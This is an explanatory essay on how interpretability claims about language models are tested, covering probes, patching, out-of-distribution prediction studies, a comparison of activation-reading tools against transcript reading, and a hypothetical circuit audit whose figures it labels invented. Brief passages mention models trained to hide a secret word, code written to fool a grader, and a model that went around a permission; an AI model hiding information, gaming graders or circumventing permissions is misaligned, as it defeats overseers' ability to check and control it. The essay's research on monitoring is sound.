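| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

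Probes provide the first kind of evidence, and ablation and patching provide the second. If patching a set of components shifts the model's answers, those components are enough to shift them but may not be necessary, because another route could produce the same answers, as in the XOR network. Steering, where researchers push the activations in a chosen direction, has a similar limit. A direction that makes a model refuse more often can be used to control refusals, but it may mix refusal with something else, such as general caution.

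Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual evidence exceptionally difficult to get. In one respect it should be easier to get with a model than with a person. A doctor can't repeat a patient's week without the drug, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random draws and change one activation. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed, such as whether to let later layers compensate for the change. That choice can affect whether we conclude that the component was necessary, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual.

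In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the methods support. That figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", which some researchers use loosely by convention. Joshi and colleagues don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

Neel Nanda and others, who argue for "pragmatic" interpretability, would worry less about the wording. They think researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals, and judge a method by how well it does on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere. So even a pragmatist needs to know how a method does on inputs that nobody used to develop it.

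### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Prediction on new inputs is the strongest check on an explanation, because there is no particular reason to expect a mechanism that fits only its original prompts to get new ones right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that has to choose a gender. Its internals can be read as using a person's profession as a stand-in for gender, or as using gender directly. Both readings are reproducible, so only an input on which they predict different translations, perhaps a sentence about a male nurse, can decide between them.

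*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict when the model will be right. In one task, Llama 3 8B says whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier work had found that the model checks the price against each bound and combines the results. For a new prompt, Huang and colleagues take the activations that should hold the result of a check and insert them into runs on other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the outputs change as the mechanism implies, they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is right.

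They compared this with two methods that ignore the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, and the other trains a probe on the last token of the prompt to recognise right answers. The scores below give the chance that a method rates a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with another currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
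| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Check of the mechanism | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would have chosen the probe. But across five tasks, each with two kinds of changed input, checking the mechanism did best in eight of the ten settings. Its advantage was smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where researchers know little about the mechanism beyond how the model picks an option. On ordinary MMLU questions, the model's confidence did slightly better.

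This also suggests a partial answer to Sutter and colleagues. Huang and colleagues propose that when two maps have similar interchange accuracy, we should prefer the one that better predicts the model's correctness. Some of the representations they found had strong effects on the output but predicted correctness badly, so the two measures can differ. But these experiments used linear maps and mechanisms that were already known, mostly in a single model. It would be useful to test whether the flexible maps that fit random networks also predict correctness badly.

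A successful prediction doesn't prove that the predicted cause is the real one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer on every training example:

- Counting. Accept if there are as many opening as closing brackets.
- Nesting. Accept only if, in addition, no closing bracket comes before its partner.

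The rules disagree about strings such as ")(()", which satisfy the counting rule but aren't properly nested. No such strings appeared in training. All the models were nearly perfect on the ordinary strings, but on the new ones some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few one-layer models instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, though using that shortcut during training would have led to many mistakes.

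Li and colleagues examined the models' attention only on ordinary strings. In some models, an attention head (one of the parts of a layer that carry out attention) singled out the places where nesting breaks down. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the researchers could predict which rule a model would follow without seeing its behaviour on those strings. Yet ablating the heads showed that some kinds had made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule, so the heads were a good sign of the rule without being its cause.

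This need not contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features make the best predictors, because the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers would be right, while Li and colleagues predicted which of many models had learned a rule. We know the attention pattern is a reliable sign only because Li and colleagues could check it across hundreds of models. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a large commercial model to check, so for those models we need interventions as well as predictions.

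The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition that runs until late 2026, applies the idea to harder problems. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as renaming the variables or adding typing errors. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The organisers found that such changes can affect even strong models. GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time in its original wording, but 60% of the time after rewording.

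On a sample of the data, a probe predicted robustness with 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), and a method that used the model's uncertainty during reasoning reached 69% (±10 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe's result is barely distinguishable from chance. The final ranking is due on 1 December 2026. A good score won't necessarily be a success for interpretability, because entrants may also use the model's output probabilities and other signals that don't require knowing its mechanism. Štefánik and colleagues plan to use about eight models and 30 hidden problems, which gives 240 test cases, though far fewer of them are independent.

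### A comparison with reading the transcript

A tool may have contributed nothing to a correct prediction credited to it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), using a system called CHIVE. An AI agent searches a model's replies, mostly to prompts from real conversations, for odd behaviour. It then edits the prompt and reruns the model to find the cause.

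In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining code with a function called randomNum. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake went from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30, so the names had evidently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs Claude could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders list labelled features.

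None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the researchers varied how often Claude could use a tool and how much each use returned. The change in score, on the same scale as Huang and colleagues' figures, ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second target model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

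The tools sometimes helped. For randomNum, one tool's output described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the names. In other cases, the output missed the cause or misled Claude. The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which Claude could already see. When the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language descriptions identified that part of the prompt as the cause only 0.6% of the time. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the tools supplied observations, but the question was about an intervention.

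These tools had done better in earlier studies, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. The word stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt.

The result doesn't apply to patching or steering. Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment that Claude had to predict. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how much Claude's predictions could have improved. Most of the behaviours were simple, and in a post about the study, the researchers suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces in the activations.

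Karvonen and colleagues also consider what the result means for Anthropic, where three of the four work and which uses activation-reading tools in its safety reports. In one report, Anthropic claimed that a model regarded its way around a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have gone around the permission had it thought that was illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and Karvonen and colleagues think causal claims from these tools should count only as suggestive evidence.

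The tools may be better for suggesting causes than for testing them. To check, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had led researchers to an explanation. They described each behaviour, without the explanation, to two older Claude models that couldn't have read the publication. In all four cases, both models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are very few, but they show why researchers reporting on a tool should say what someone could have guessed without it.

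### An audit of one circuit

Suppose a researcher claims that 50 units in a language model compute the last digit of a two-digit sum from only the last digits of the two numbers. The figures in this audit are invented, but the steps would suit many real claims.

The auditor first lists the rival explanations. The units might encode the whole sum, which the model has memorized or computed elsewhere, or they might contain information about the last digit that the intact model doesn't use. Either would make the units look like a last-digit circuit on a simple test.

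Next, the auditor fixes the criterion before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most favorable measure afterwards. The auditor will set every unit outside the circuit in the same layers to its average activation, then count how often the model still gets the last digit right on 500 sums not used to find the circuit. The circuit scores 62%.

That sounds good, since guessing a digit would give 10%. But perhaps many groups of 50 units would do as well. The auditor draws 1,000 random groups of the same size from the same layers, and 30 of them score at least 62%:

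p = (1 + 30) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.03

The circuit does better than most random groups, but the calculation assumes that the researcher tested only one circuit. If they tried twenty and reported the best, the best of twenty random circuits would do as well about 47% of the time, the same problem as with the twenty guessing models. Testing on fresh sums doesn't solve it here, because a random group that does well on one set of sums will probably do well on another. A fair test compares the reported circuit with the best of twenty random groups, repeating the draw many times. The auditor should also run the researcher's search on randomised copies of the network, as Méloux and colleagues propose, to see whether it finds equally good circuits there.

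An intervention can then separate the rivals. The auditor runs the model on 36 + 59 but replaces the activations of the 50 units with those from 26 + 40:

| What the units do | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Find the last digit from 6 and 0 | 96 |
| Carry the whole sum | 66 |
| Nothing that the intact model relies on | 95 |

If 160 of 200 such swaps give the first kind of answer, the result supports the claim, since it would be unlikely under either rival explanation. The other 40 still need explaining. Other units may also help to find the last digit.

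Finally, the auditor predicts a result that nobody has seen. Suppose the units respond only weakly when the numbers end in 7 and 8, although the model gets those two-digit sums right. If the claim also holds for longer numbers, the model should get the last digit wrong more often on three-digit sums with those endings. The auditor writes down this prediction, then tests 200 such sums and 200 whose numbers end in 6 and 9. Both groups involve a carry, because if only the first did, someone who had never looked inside the model could have made the same prediction just from knowing that carrying is hard.

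If the model gets 36 last digits wrong in the first group and 10 in the second, the difference is much larger than chance would usually produce. The researcher can say that these units help this model find the last digit of sums of up to three digits, but can't call them *the* last-digit circuit, because 30 random groups of units did just as well on the first test. If the two groups have similar error rates, the claim may still be true of two-digit sums, and the researcher should limit it to those.
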